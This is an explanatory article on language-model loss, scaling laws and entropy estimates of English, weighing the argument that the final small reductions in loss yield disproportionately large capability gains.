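# Whether small late reductions in language-model loss bring disproportionately large gains in capability

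## What a language model's loss measures

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to everything that could come next in a text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start out as language models. Developers train the model by running a neural network over trillions of words and adjusting it to give higher probability to the words that follow. The *loss* is the model's average error in predicting the next word. Larger networks, more text and more computing power reduce the loss along a smooth curve that gradually flattens.

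Researchers disagree about the value of the small, late reductions in loss on the flat part of that curve. On one view they are the most valuable, because by then only reasoning and knowledge of the world can still improve the predictions. The dispute now matters in practice because Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies use the loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

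### Next-token prediction

A language model predicts *tokens*, which are usually words or parts of words. A separate component, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which in current systems often has 100,000 entries or more. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The loss at that position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0.

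The loss is the average of these penalties over held-out text, meaning text that developers kept out of training. It also goes by the names cross-entropy and log-perplexity. In symbols, for a text of T tokens,

L = −(1/T) × Σ log q(token t | all tokens before t),

where q is the model's probability.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain the calculation. The probabilities below are invented, and the first word is only context.

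| Text so far | Next token | p | −ln p (nats) | −log₂ p (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 | 4.32 |
| I really | like | 0.20 | 1.61 | 2.32 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.01 | 4.61 | 6.64 |
| **Average** | | | **3.07** | **4.43** |

The loss uses a logarithm because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. This model gives the whole continuation a probability of 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Because of the logarithm, subtracting a fixed amount from the loss multiplies the typical probability per token (strictly, the geometric mean) by a fixed factor. A fall of 0.07 nats is hard to see on a chart, but it raises that probability by about 7 percent.

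### Nats, bits and perplexity

Loss is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms and in bits when calculated with base-2 logarithms. One nat equals 1.443 bits. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits to record an event of probability p, so a good predictor is also a good compressor, and Pachocki treats prediction and compression as equivalent. The continuation in the example has 22 characters, counting spaces, which a computer normally stores in 176 bits, while a code based on the model's probabilities would use about 13.3 bits.

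*Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss in nats. Here it is e^3.07, or 21.5, so the model's uncertainty at each step is about that of a choice among 21 or 22 equally likely tokens. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1, and a model that spreads its probability evenly has a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000, an even spread gives a loss of 11.5 nats, roughly where an untrained network starts.

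Both figures are averages per token. To get an average per unit of text, divide the total by characters or bytes instead. The 13.3 bits over 22 characters come to 0.60 bits per character. *Byte Language Models* (2026) states the general conversion:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss in nats per token ÷ 0.693).

A plain English letter takes one byte, so the per-character and per-byte figures are equal for English letters, but they differ in other scripts. Khmer characters typically take three bytes each, according to *Apples to Apples?* (2026), a paper on comparing models across languages.

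### The entropy floor and the reducible loss

No predictor can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose a passage reads "The coin came up" and the next word is *heads* half the time and *tails* half the time. A predictor that knows these odds still has an average loss of 0.69 nats. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.7 and tails 0.3 has a loss of 0.36 nats when heads comes up and 1.20 when tails does, for an average of 0.78. Of that average, 0.69 comes from the coin's unpredictability and 0.09 from the model's incorrect odds.

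The same split holds for all text. Write P for the true probabilities and Q for the model's. Then

loss = H(P) + KL(P‖Q).

H(P), the average of −log P, is the entropy of the text, or how surprising it would be even to someone who knew the true probabilities at every point. KL(P‖Q), the average of log(P/Q), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match throughout. Adding the two averages cancels log P and leaves the average of −log Q, which is the loss. Both averages run over text as it actually occurs, so each situation counts in proportion to how often it occurs, and a rare one adds almost nothing however badly the model handles it.

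The entropy term is the *entropy floor*, and the loss above it is the *reducible loss*. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, interpret the two parts of their measured loss curves this way and describe the reducible part as the information that "remain[s] to be understood" by the model. Their interpretation requires the assumption, which they state, that an infinitely large network with unlimited data could match the true distribution exactly.

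The floor is hard to measure. Nearly every long passage occurs only once, so nobody can count what usually follows it. Researchers can bound the floor from above, since any model's loss is at least as high as the entropy. The floor also depends on how much of the preceding text the predictor sees. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) trained small models on two collections of text and measured how next-token loss fell as the visible context grew. It fell roughly as a power of the context length, with an exponent of about 0.33 for simple machine-written stories and 0.27 for Wikipedia articles. At the Wikipedia rate, doubling the context removes about a sixth of the loss that longer context could still remove. "The" entropy of text therefore means the entropy given all the preceding text, a limit that researchers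 estimate by extrapolation.

### The scaling law

As developers add computing power, the reducible loss shrinks in a regular way. The usual formula, or *scaling law*, is a power law plus a constant:

L(C) = E + (C₀/C)^a.

C is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, E is the entropy floor, C₀ sets the scale, and the exponent a determines how quickly the second term shrinks as C grows. Henighan and colleagues found curves of this shape for images, video and mathematics problems. For language they could fit only a power law with no constant term, and they wrote that they could not meaningfully estimate the entropy even with the largest models of the time.

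The best-known fit with a floor came two years later. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

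L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The first term is the floor, in nats per token. The second is the penalty for a network of finite size, and the third is the penalty for finite training. The team used its results to design Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and the formula is now known by that name.

Training compute C is about 6ND operations, so the lowest achievable loss can be written as a function of C alone by choosing the best split between N and D for each C. At that split, both penalties shrink as C to the power −αβ/(α+β), which is about −0.15 for α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A tenfold rise in compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.15, or about 0.7, a reduction of about 30 percent.

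The table applies the fit to compute budgets starting at Chinchilla's own, about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. It uses the less rounded constants that *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, recovered from the original paper's source files.

| Compute | Reducible loss (nats) | Total loss (nats) | Fall in total | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's budget | 0.224 | 1.918 | | 6.81 |
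| 10 times | 0.157 | 1.850 | 3.5% | 6.36 |
| 100 times | 0.110 | 1.803 | 2.5% | 6.07 |
| 1,000 times | 0.077 | 1.770 | 1.8% | 5.87 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.693 | | 5.44 |

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by 30 percent, so halving the reducible loss takes nearly 90 times the compute. A thousandfold increase removes about two thirds of the reducible loss but lowers the total loss by less than 8 percent. A plot of the total loss therefore looks almost flat, even though the reducible loss is still falling by the same proportion.

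These constants are a historical example, and they are uncertain. When *Chinchilla Scaling* refitted the formula to 240 of the original data points, the constant in the data term came out at about 2,085 instead of 410.7, with a standard error of nearly 1,300. The fit chooses all five constants together, so uncertainty in one of them makes the floor uncertain too. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw some curvature that a pure power law does not capture, so extrapolating from small models gave different results than extrapolating from large ones. Developers also no longer follow the recipe of about 20 training tokens per parameter. As the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, that recipe is optimal only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. Companies now train small models on far more tokens than it recommends because small models are cheap to run. A fit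 from 2022 also cannot show how close today's models are to the floor.

### Why losses from different sources do not compare

A language model's loss depends on the text it is measured on, so a figure such as 1.9 nats means little unless that text is specified. Hoffmann and colleagues measured Chinchilla's loss in bits per byte on a collection of many kinds of writing. It was 0.34 on computer code from GitHub, 0.67 on general web pages and 1.11 on a set of mathematics exercises. Compared with Gopher, an older model four times its size, Chinchilla had a loss 16 percent lower on old books but under 3 percent lower on the mathematics. The ranking of models can also change with the text. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Jurassic-1 on most of the collection, but a higher one on the mathematics and on chat logs. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) introduced a benchmark so that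 researchers would measure perplexity on many kinds of text rather than assume that one result carries over to the rest.

Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer. In the chocolate sentence, a second tokenizer might split the last word into *choc* and *olate*, to which the model assigns probabilities of 0.0125 and 0.8. Their product is still 0.01, so the prediction has not changed. But the total penalty of 9.21 nats is now spread over four tokens instead of three, so the loss drops from 3.07 to 2.30 nats per token and the perplexity from 21.5 to 10. The distortion can be much larger in real cases. When a script was absent from the model's training data, the tokenizer splits it into fragments as small as single bytes. *Apples to Apples?* notes that the longer sequence then makes the perplexity look low, although the model has no real knowledge of the language.

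The standard remedy is to divide the total loss by the text's length in words or bytes instead of tokens. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends bits per byte, or perplexity per word or per byte, and in the chocolate example none of these changes with the tokenizer. The Chinchilla paper's data figures imply about 3.75 bytes of web text per token, so its floor of 1.69 nats per token converts to about 0.65 bits per byte.

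Bits per byte solves only part of the problem, though. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, considered untrained models that assign equal probability to every token. Their scores differ even though none has learned anything, because a larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but a higher loss on each token, and the two effects do not cancel out. On English web text, the score is best with a vocabulary of about 24,000. Two published tokenizers, each with a vocabulary of 200,000, differed by 0.88 bits per byte before any training, which is more than Chinchilla's entire score on web pages.

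Some of that distortion remains after training. Schaeffer and Koyejo also looked at models that other researchers had trained with the same network design and documents but 85 different tokenizers. Bits per byte on a set of school mathematics problems explained less than a tenth of the variation in how many problems the models solved, partly because the scores were noisy. These results concern comparisons between tokenizers, so they don't affect the more common comparison, in which one team keeps its text and tokenizer fixed and tracks how the loss falls from model to model.

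OpenAI measures its loss on a fixed held-out set taken from its own codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Anthropic uses different data and units, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, a caveat that *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to Anthropic itself. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises the concern that, within OpenAI's own series, the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change.

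### Pretraining and post-training

Everything above concerns *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a network learns to predict text. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and is not yet much of an assistant. In *post-training*, developers first train the model further on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. Raschka describes pretraining as the source of the model's knowledge and post-training as what lets the model access it. The loss that companies report is the base model's. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that this loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still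 calls the loss an excellent research tool because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But two assistants built from the same base model have the same pretraining loss, even if only one of them can finish a day's programming work.

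## The argument that the last bits are the deepest

The best-known argument for the value of late reductions in loss comes from *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay about GPT-3 by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, was 117 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to do so. Branwen explains such abilities by arguing that a model trained to predict text learns the easy patterns first. Once it has learned spelling and grammar, it can correct most of its remaining errors only through knowledge of the world and reasoning, so he concludes that "the final few bits are the most valuable bits."

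The premise is still current at OpenAI. Pachocki writes that the many methods for building AI systems mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data.

### From letter frequencies to common sense

Branwen describes training as a descent through levels of loss, measured in bits per character. His figures are illustrative, based on watching small networks learn text one character at a time.

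| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned by then |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: each of the 256 possible bytes gets the same probability |
| About 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, plus punctuation, plurals and possessives |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to occur near one another |
| About 2 | How words such as "after" relate the words around them |
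| 1 to 2 | Consistent pronouns, genres, and passages that sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | What people know, on Branwen's estimate of human performance |

The early gains come fast because every character is evidence of letter frequencies. The model learns vocabulary more slowly, since any given word appears only occasionally. It then learns associations. After "Jefferson", a model should put some probability on a W, and if the W appears, nearly all of it on "ashington". Near 2 bits, the model starts to use the word "after" in "Jefferson was President after" to predict what follows. Older programs that predict from counts of short word sequences fall behind around this level, because they cannot keep track of things like an open bracket. Each further reduction of 0.1 bits takes more training than the one before.

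From this point on, mistakes that any reader would notice barely affect the average. Branwen's example is a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream "because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that always gets the pronoun right, rather than choosing between *he* and *she* at random, reduces its loss at that word by one bit. The sentence has 73 characters, so the reduction is about 0.014 bits per character, and Branwen puts it at under 0.02. Over a whole book it would be smaller, since most sentences do not involve such a choice. When a person is alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later, Branwen puts the error at less than ten-thousandths of a bit per character.

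He attributes the whole gap between that level and human performance, more than 0.4 bits, to mistakes of this kind, such as predicting that ice cream will melt in a freezer or losing track of who is scheming against whom at a dinner party. He asks how anyone could deny that a model understood if it could predict every text as well as a person. The human figure is a weak point in this argument because it rests on people's guesses at upcoming letters. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind who summarized the essay for the *Alignment Newsletter* (2021), attached "lots of uncertainty" to it. Chinchilla's loss on web pages, 0.67 bits per byte, is already about as low as the human figure, though it was measured on different text.

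Shah also gives a reason to expect models to learn the deep material late. If a text says that a man has six eggs and finds fourteen more, predicting the total requires addition. But any single piece of knowledge helps predict so few words that it lowers the average loss only slightly, so a model learns it after the easier gains have run out.

Branwen supports his conclusion with a passage by Collobert and colleagues in *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011), an early paper on neural networks for language. They observed that people who guess letters draw on everything they know about language and the world. They asked whether a machine could learn grammar and "the nature of the world" from the 0.2 bits per character that separate people from simple statistical models. The 0.2 is apparently the difference between two results they cite, 1.46 bits for a statistical model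 and 1.25 for people.

Branwen's excerpt stops at the question, but Collobert and colleagues went on to argue that the loss was the wrong thing to train on. They wrote that the most frequent phrases largely determine its value, although a rare but grammatical phrase is just as important for learning syntax. They also doubted that anyone could measure such small differences without enormous amounts of text. Instead, they trained their network to score a window of real text higher, by a fixed margin, than the same window with its middle word replaced. The network then had to tell good text from bad, but didn't have to estimate how common each phrase was. Like Branwen, they thought the small remainder matters, but they drew the opposite practical lesson. GPT-2 and GPT-3 later succeeded with the ordinary prediction loss, so Collobert and colleagues seem to have given up on it too early.

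### Depth, value and rate

Branwen draws an analogy with human decisions. Almost everyone can pick up a mug of tea or walk down stairs. People differ in how they handle rare choices, and one bad decision among millions can put someone in jail or kill them. A tiny improvement in the average quality of a person's decisions could therefore be worth a great deal if it affected the right ones.

The analogy makes it plausible that rare things can matter, but it doesn't show that they are intellectually hard. Declining to drive home drunk may be the most important decision of someone's year, and it takes no great intellect. Branwen's argument runs together several claims that can be true or false separately:

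- The *depth claim* is that only modelling the world and reasoning can remove the loss that remains.
- The *value claim* is that abilities learned late matter more than their share of the loss suggests.
- The *rate claim* is that capability rises faster per unit of loss as the loss approaches the entropy floor.

Even if the last reductions in loss require the deepest modelling, they could add little useful capability. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that much of predicting human text is predicting human mistakes. To predict the particular wrong answer a weak student gives to an algebra problem, for example, a model may need to know both the algebra and how that student tends to misunderstand it. Predicting the mistake takes deep modelling but does little for a user who wants the right answer.

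The value claim could also hold without the rate claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's loss falls from 8 bits to 0.9 and its capability rises from 0 to 100 points. The fall from 8 to 1.2 brings 25 points, the next 0.1 bits bring 50, the 0.1 after that 20, and the last 0.1 only 5. The final 0.3 bits are 4 percent of the fall in loss but account for 75 percent of the capability, so the late abilities matter far more than their share of the fall suggests. But the gain per bit peaks and then drops as the loss nears its floor. This would happen if reasoning emerged at around 1.1 bits and most of the remaining loss came from trivia.

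That possibility is realistic, and it threatens the depth claim. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay on the practice of training large models, reports that good models often predict difficult mathematics and code better than random web text. A mathematical argument is fairly predictable to a reader who follows it, while a stranger's blog contains odd word choices, sudden tangents and the names of private acquaintances. Much of the blog's unpredictability is part of the entropy floor. A model could remove some of the rest by storing more facts about obscure people and places, which would lower the loss without improving its reasoning.

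### The arithmetic of a rare inference

In March 2023, the day after the release of GPT-4, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, described an especially demanding prediction to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA (Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). He asked Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and unclear clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to reveal the guilty person's name. The task is to predict the next word. Sutskever argued that better predictions of words like that one require a better understanding of the book. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) quotes the general principle behind the example, that the network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text".

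Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens and eight equally plausible suspects, each with a one-token name. A model that cannot infer the culprit from the clues can do no better than to give each name a probability of 1/8, for a loss of 3 bits on the token that names the culprit. A model that can infer the culprit has almost no loss on that token. Averaged over the book, the difference is about 0.00003 bits per token.

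The general rule is simple:

fall in average loss = share of tokens affected × bits saved on each.

Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on an inference that a model cannot make, and the model's loss on each such token is 10 bits, meaning it gives the right answer a probability of about one in 1,000. If the model then learns the inference perfectly, its loss on those tokens falls to zero, and its average loss falls by 10/10,000, or 0.001 bits per token. On the Chinchilla fit, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 0.097 bits per token, so the reduction from learning this inference is about 1 percent as large.

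A model can gain a complete new ability while its loss falls by too little to see on a chart. This is the strongest support that arithmetic can give the claim that small late reductions in loss bring disproportionately large gains in capability. But very different improvements can produce the same fall, so the loss is hard to interpret.

| Improvement | Share of tokens | Bits saved on each | Fall in average loss |
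|---|---|---|---|
| A rare inference goes from hopeless to certain | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.001 |
| Commas become slightly easier to predict | 1 in 20 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| The probability of every correct token rises by 0.07 percent | All | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Even when a model correctly predicts the murderer's name, the prediction alone does not show how the model reached it. The model could have followed the clues, relied on detective writers' habit of picking the least suspicious guest, or recalled a review in the training text that gave away the ending. All of these lower the loss equally. When Huang asked about reasoning, Sutskever himself said that it was not yet at the level of GPT-4's other abilities, and that asking a model to think out loud helped a great deal.

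### The weak-signal objection

An ability that barely reduces the loss also has little influence on training. Each training step adjusts the network to reduce the average loss on a batch of text. An inference worth 0.001 bits per token contributes very little to that adjustment, and it competes with everything else the network could learn from the batch. The rarity that makes a late ability look valuable relative to its effect on the loss may therefore prevent the model from learning it.

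Branwen raised this problem himself. He calls the argument "logically impeccable" but says it never convinced him, because it felt like a magic trick. Computer science has many methods that solve every problem in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe in practice, and text prediction might have been another. It might have needed more text than exists or models far too large to build, or the network design might have been incapable of abstraction. A model might also have kept improving its surface predictions, absorbing more facts without ever learning to reason.

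*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* develops the last worry in detail, using a picture it describes as oversimplified. A network learns frequent patterns first and rarer ones later, until it runs out of capacity or new data, or until the useful signal in each update is so faint that the network forgets as fast as it learns. On ordinary web text, it learns forum styles, gossip and news before any serious mathematics. Early on, mathematical ability improves as web-text loss falls, because the model is learning a bit of everything. At larger scale, further reductions in web-text loss improve mathematical ability only very slowly. If that is right, the rate claim is false for mathematics on plain web text.

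There are good replies to the objection. A signal that is weak relative to the rest of the text can still be common in absolute terms. An inference that affects one token in 10,000 affects a hundred million tokens in a training run of a trillion. The logarithm in the loss also helps, because it gives a heavy penalty when the model assigned a very low probability to the token that appears. nostalgebraist argues from the shape of the loss that extra capacity goes disproportionately to whatever a model does worst, so larger models get a little better at everything at once. On that view, reasoning improves gradually throughout training, not only after the model has learned the easier material.

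Whether a hundred million examples are enough depends on how much they have in common. If one skill covers all of them, their signals add up. But if they split into a million unrelated kinds, each kind has only a hundred examples, and the model may do just as well to memorize them. Branwen uses addition to argue for a shared skill. He estimates that a network could store tens of thousands of individual sums in the space it would need for a general method of adding. But there are a million ordered pairs of whole numbers below 1,000, and once the text contains enough different sums, a network that has learned the general method has a lower loss and a simpler solution than one that memorizes them.

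His own account, though, implies that the very last bits need not be the deepest, contrary to his slogan. He notes that the rarest problems may offer too few examples for anything better than memorization. General reasoning is more useful for problems of intermediate rarity, which are similar enough to others for a shared method to work but different enough that memorizing each one is inefficient.

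Developers can also change how often an ability is needed in the training text. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* recommends training on text that closely matches the abilities a developer wants, and credits this with much of the progress that lets today's small models outperform the largest models of a few years ago. In the arithmetic above, suppose curation raises the share of tokens that depend on the inference from one in 10,000 to one in 100. Learning the same ability then lowers the loss by 0.1 bits per token instead of 0.001. The capability gained per unit of loss therefore depends partly on the text used to measure the loss.

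### What GPT-3 added, and a slip of units

GPT-3 persuaded Branwen that the argument worked in practice. nostalgebraist explains why so much depends on that evidence by splitting the enthusiasts' argument into four steps: (1) more compute and data will keep lowering the loss; (2) the loss may eventually reach the entropy floor; (3) a model at the floor would have a large fraction of all human abilities; and (4) those abilities will arrive soon enough to matter. nostalgebraist accepts the first three steps but disputes the fourth.

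To show that the fourth step needs its own evidence, nostalgebraist imagines that most of the important abilities lie in a final sliver of loss just above the floor. The depth, value and rate claims could all be true in that world and still be of no practical use. On the Chinchilla fit, cutting the reducible loss to 1 percent of its current value takes about ten trillion times the compute. Nobody could measure a sufficiently thin sliver either. If the loss on individual tokens varies with a standard deviation of 3 bits, and the tokens are independent, measuring the average with a standard error of 0.001 bits requires about 9 million tokens of test text, and a standard error of a millionth of a bit requires about 9 trillion. Comparing two models on the same text would need less.

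Branwen's evidence that abilities arrive sooner was the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but he mixed up his units when he compared them. He converted GPT-2's perplexity of about 10 with a base-2 logarithm, which gives 3.3 bits per token. For GPT-3 he used a scaling formula, 2.57 × 3,640^−0.048, which gives 1.73 nats per token. He compared the two numbers directly and concluded that GPT-3 had roughly halved the loss. The table gives both models' losses in the same units and includes the successor he imagined, with a thousand times GPT-3's compute.

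| Model | Nats per token | Bits per token | Perplexity | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.30 | 3.32 | 10 | |
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 2.50 | 5.6 | 25% |
| Hypothetical successor | 1.24 | 1.80 | 3.5 | 28% |

The loss fell by about a quarter. This is approximate because the two figures come from different papers, which may not have used the same held-out text. The successor's figure is even less certain, since the formula has no entropy floor and may overestimate how far the loss can fall. All these losses are per token, so they cannot be placed directly on the per-character scale that Branwen used for the stages of learning.

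The correction partly helps his case. If GPT-3 really was a large advance on GPT-2, it came from half the proportional fall in loss that he had supposed. But the correction doesn't support his claim that the rate of improvement is rising, because comparing two models gives only one rate, and showing a rise requires at least two.

nostalgebraist also questioned how large the advance was. With a few worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on most benchmarks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had received extra training on each task. Either the prompts were hiding much of GPT-3's ability, or the added size had bought surprisingly little. nostalgebraist expected larger models to become more reliable without gaining new kinds of ability, a forecast that has aged badly, and had already stopped endorsing parts of the essay by the time it appeared. The complaint about measurement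 was sound all the same, because a poor prompt can make a capable model look weak.

After a 50 percent fall in loss had brought so much, Branwen asked what a further fall of about 30 percent would bring, and answered that he did not know. The two percentages are based on different units. In the same units, the further fall is slightly larger in proportion than the first.

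## How far models are from the limit of predictability

The argument that small late reductions in loss bring disproportionately large gains depends on models getting close to the entropy floor. Nobody knows whether they are, because measuring a person's or a model's loss gives only an upper bound on that floor, and all estimates below the measured losses rest on extrapolation or doubtful assumptions.

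### Guessing and betting

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon began with letter counts. In an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, each symbol carries 4.76 bits if all are equally likely. Accounting for letter frequencies lowers this to 4.03 bits, knowing the preceding letter lowers it to 3.32, and knowing the preceding two lowers it to about 3.1. Shannon had no tables for longer sequences, so he relied on people's implicit knowledge of the statistics of their language.

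Shannon had a subject guess each letter of an unfamiliar passage in turn until the guess was right, and recorded how many guesses each letter took. The list of numbers holds as much information as the passage, because an identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could use it to rebuild the text. Most of the numbers are 1, so the list is highly predictable.

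The main test used 100 samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, and the subject could consult frequency tables and a dictionary. When the subject could see the 100 preceding letters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. Shannon calculated from the full set of guess counts that the entropy lay between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

The range is wide because guesses do not show how confident the guesser was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a subject gets 80 percent of letters on the first guess and the rest on the second. If every letter was an 80–20 choice between two candidates, the entropy is 0.72 bits per letter. If instead 60 percent of the letters were certain and the other 40 percent were even choices between two candidates, the subject's score would be the same, but the entropy would be only 0.40 bits per letter.

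The sample was also small. Shannon's upper limit rose from 1.7 bits with 13 letters known to 2.1 bits with 14, although extra context cannot raise the true entropy. His proof of the lower limit covers only an ideal guesser, though rough calculations led him to think the limit held for people too. In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney later played the game with computer models of known entropy to see where in the range the true value tends to fall, and suggested that the entropy of English is 1.1 bits or less.

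In 1978 Cover and King replaced the guesses with bets, which do reveal confidence. Their subjects divided their capital among the possible next letters at odds of 27 for 1. A subject who bets a fraction b of the capital on the letter that appears ends the round with 27b times as much. After n letters, as Tune (2013), in *Information Theory*, sets out,

entropy estimate = log₂ 27 − (1/n) × log₂(final capital ÷ starting capital).

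This equals the average of −log₂ b, which is a language model's loss with bets in place of probabilities. Tune gives 1.34 bits for the Jefferson biography, which means the capital grew more than tenfold per letter on average.

*The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) reports that individual bettors ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits and that a weighted combination of their bets reached 1.25. Cover and King called Shannon's lower figure "a lower bound to an upper bound". It is a bound on how well his subject predicted, so a better predictor could go below it. Cover and King also pointed out that English comes from many sources, each with its own entropy.

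### Letting models play the game

Shannon's subject saw at most 100 letters, or about 20 words. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, gave the same task to four language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with far more preceding text. After 100 characters of web text, the models' losses were within Shannon's range. The losses kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. On poetry, the loss was higher and seemed to level off.

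Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, extended the measurement to about 131,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. They tested four models of up to 70 billion parameters on 500 historical books and 500 long scientific documents. The loss fell with every doubling of the context, and their fitted exponents imply that each doubling brought between 77 and 83 percent of the gain of the one before. If that pattern continued forever, all further context together would reduce the loss by four to six times as much as the next doubling alone.

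So distant text can still improve prediction, but the gain needn't involve deep understanding. A name or stock phrase is easier to predict if it also appeared fifty pages earlier. Scheibner and colleagues also suggest that a longer passage may simply help the model identify the kind of text. That can't fully explain the gain in books and scientific papers, because order matters too. When Lufkin and colleagues shuffled blocks of the earlier text but left the nearest block in place, the text helped prediction less.

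The table sets the older estimates beside two losses of modern models.

| Predictor | Text | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| One person guessing (Shannon) | Jefferson biography | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Several people betting (Cover and King) | Jefferson biography | 1.25 |
| Letter-sequence program (Teahan and Cleary) | Jefferson biography | 1.46 |
| Chinchilla | Web pages | 0.67 (per byte) |
| Llama-3.3-70B (Zhong and colleagues) | Stories from Reddit | About 0.9 to 1.2 |

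The last row comes from *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026), in which Zhong, Sivan and colleagues measured 2.56 nats per token and assumed three to four characters per token. They interpret the result as consistent with Shannon's estimate of about 1 bit per character. The agreement is loose, since the texts differ and the experiments on the biography left out capitals and punctuation. Teahan and Cleary found that this omission alone improved compression by about 10 percent.

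The floor may also be zero. In 1990 Hilberg re-examined Shannon's data and proposed that the total information in a text grows only as the square root of its length. A text four times as long would then contain only twice the information, and the entropy per character would approach zero with enough context. Scheibner and colleagues call their curves consistent with a floor of zero, although the decline is much slower than the early data suggested. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes the modern version of Hilberg's hypothesis as allowing a positive floor, and *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) treats the question as open. A floor of exactly zero is hard to reconcile with text in which new chance events, such as lottery draws, appear at a steady rate.

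### Why a fitted floor is fragile

The constant in a scaling law is an estimate of the floor on loss. It describes a model with unlimited size and data, so estimating it requires extending the curve far beyond any model yet trained.

Fitting a floor works well when the measured loss curve has already flattened. For images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, Henighan and colleagues obtained a floor of 3.12 nats per token from one set of fits and 3.13 from another. For mathematics problems, the fit by model size gave 0.28 and the fit by compute gave 0.14. They thought a detail of the training method might explain the discrepancy. For language, they could not fit a floor.

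The data can constrain the floor only weakly, as a calculation with the Chinchilla formula shows. The middle column below repeats the losses that the formula predicts. The right-hand column gives the losses from a different power law, which has a floor almost 0.1 nats lower and declines more slowly.

| Compute | Loss with a floor of 1.693 | Loss with a floor of 1.600 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's budget | 1.918 | 1.914 |
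| 10 times | 1.850 | 1.855 |
| 100 times | 1.803 | 1.807 |
| 1,000 times | 1.770 | 1.767 |
| No limit | 1.693 | 1.600 |

Over a thousandfold range of compute, the two curves differ by at most 0.005 nats, which a small change in the training recipe could hide. But at the top of the range, the first curve is 0.077 nats above its lower limit and the second is 0.167 nats above its own, more than twice as far.

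Estimates of the actual Chinchilla constant differ by a similar amount. A replication attempt that refitted the original data put the floor at about 1.82 nats instead of 1.69. Under the refitted constants, Chinchilla's loss was about 0.16 nats above the floor, compared with about 0.23 under the original ones. This uncertainty affects any claim about how much capability a model gains by eliminating a given share of its reducible loss.

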